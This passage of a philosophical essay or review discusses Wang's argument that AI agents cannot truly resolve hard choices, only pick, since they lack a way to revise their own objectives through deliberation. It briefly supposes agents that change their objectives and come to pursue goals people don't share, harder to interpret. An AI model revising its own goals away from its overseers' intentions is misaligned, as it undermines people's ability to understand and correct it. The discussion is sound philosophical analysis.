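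The Resolution Problem would remain. An agent could flip a coin or discard all but one set of weights, but Wang calls this picking. To resolve the choice, the agent would have to come to prefer one option through deliberation that changed the agent itself. Wang says that no known technology lets artificial agents revise their objectives as people do. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes.

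This is a reason to doubt that such systems are autonomous, but it doesn't show that a preference they acquired would be unjustified. People didn't design their own capacity to learn either. And if a person resolves a hard choice by deliberating after her reasons have really run out, we can ask what the deliberation added, just as we can ask what one of Chang's commitments adds. If it uncovered a new reason, the choice may have been less evenly balanced than it seemed.

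Wang doesn't conclude that we should build agents that can resolve hard choices. Such agents might come to pursue goals we don't share, and their changing objectives might be harder to interpret. People may also want to keep some value trade-offs for themselves. But handing every hard choice to a human would be too slow for a self-driving car, though a system for allocating hospital beds could often wait for a committee to decide. Picking at random may make it harder to hold an agent accountable.
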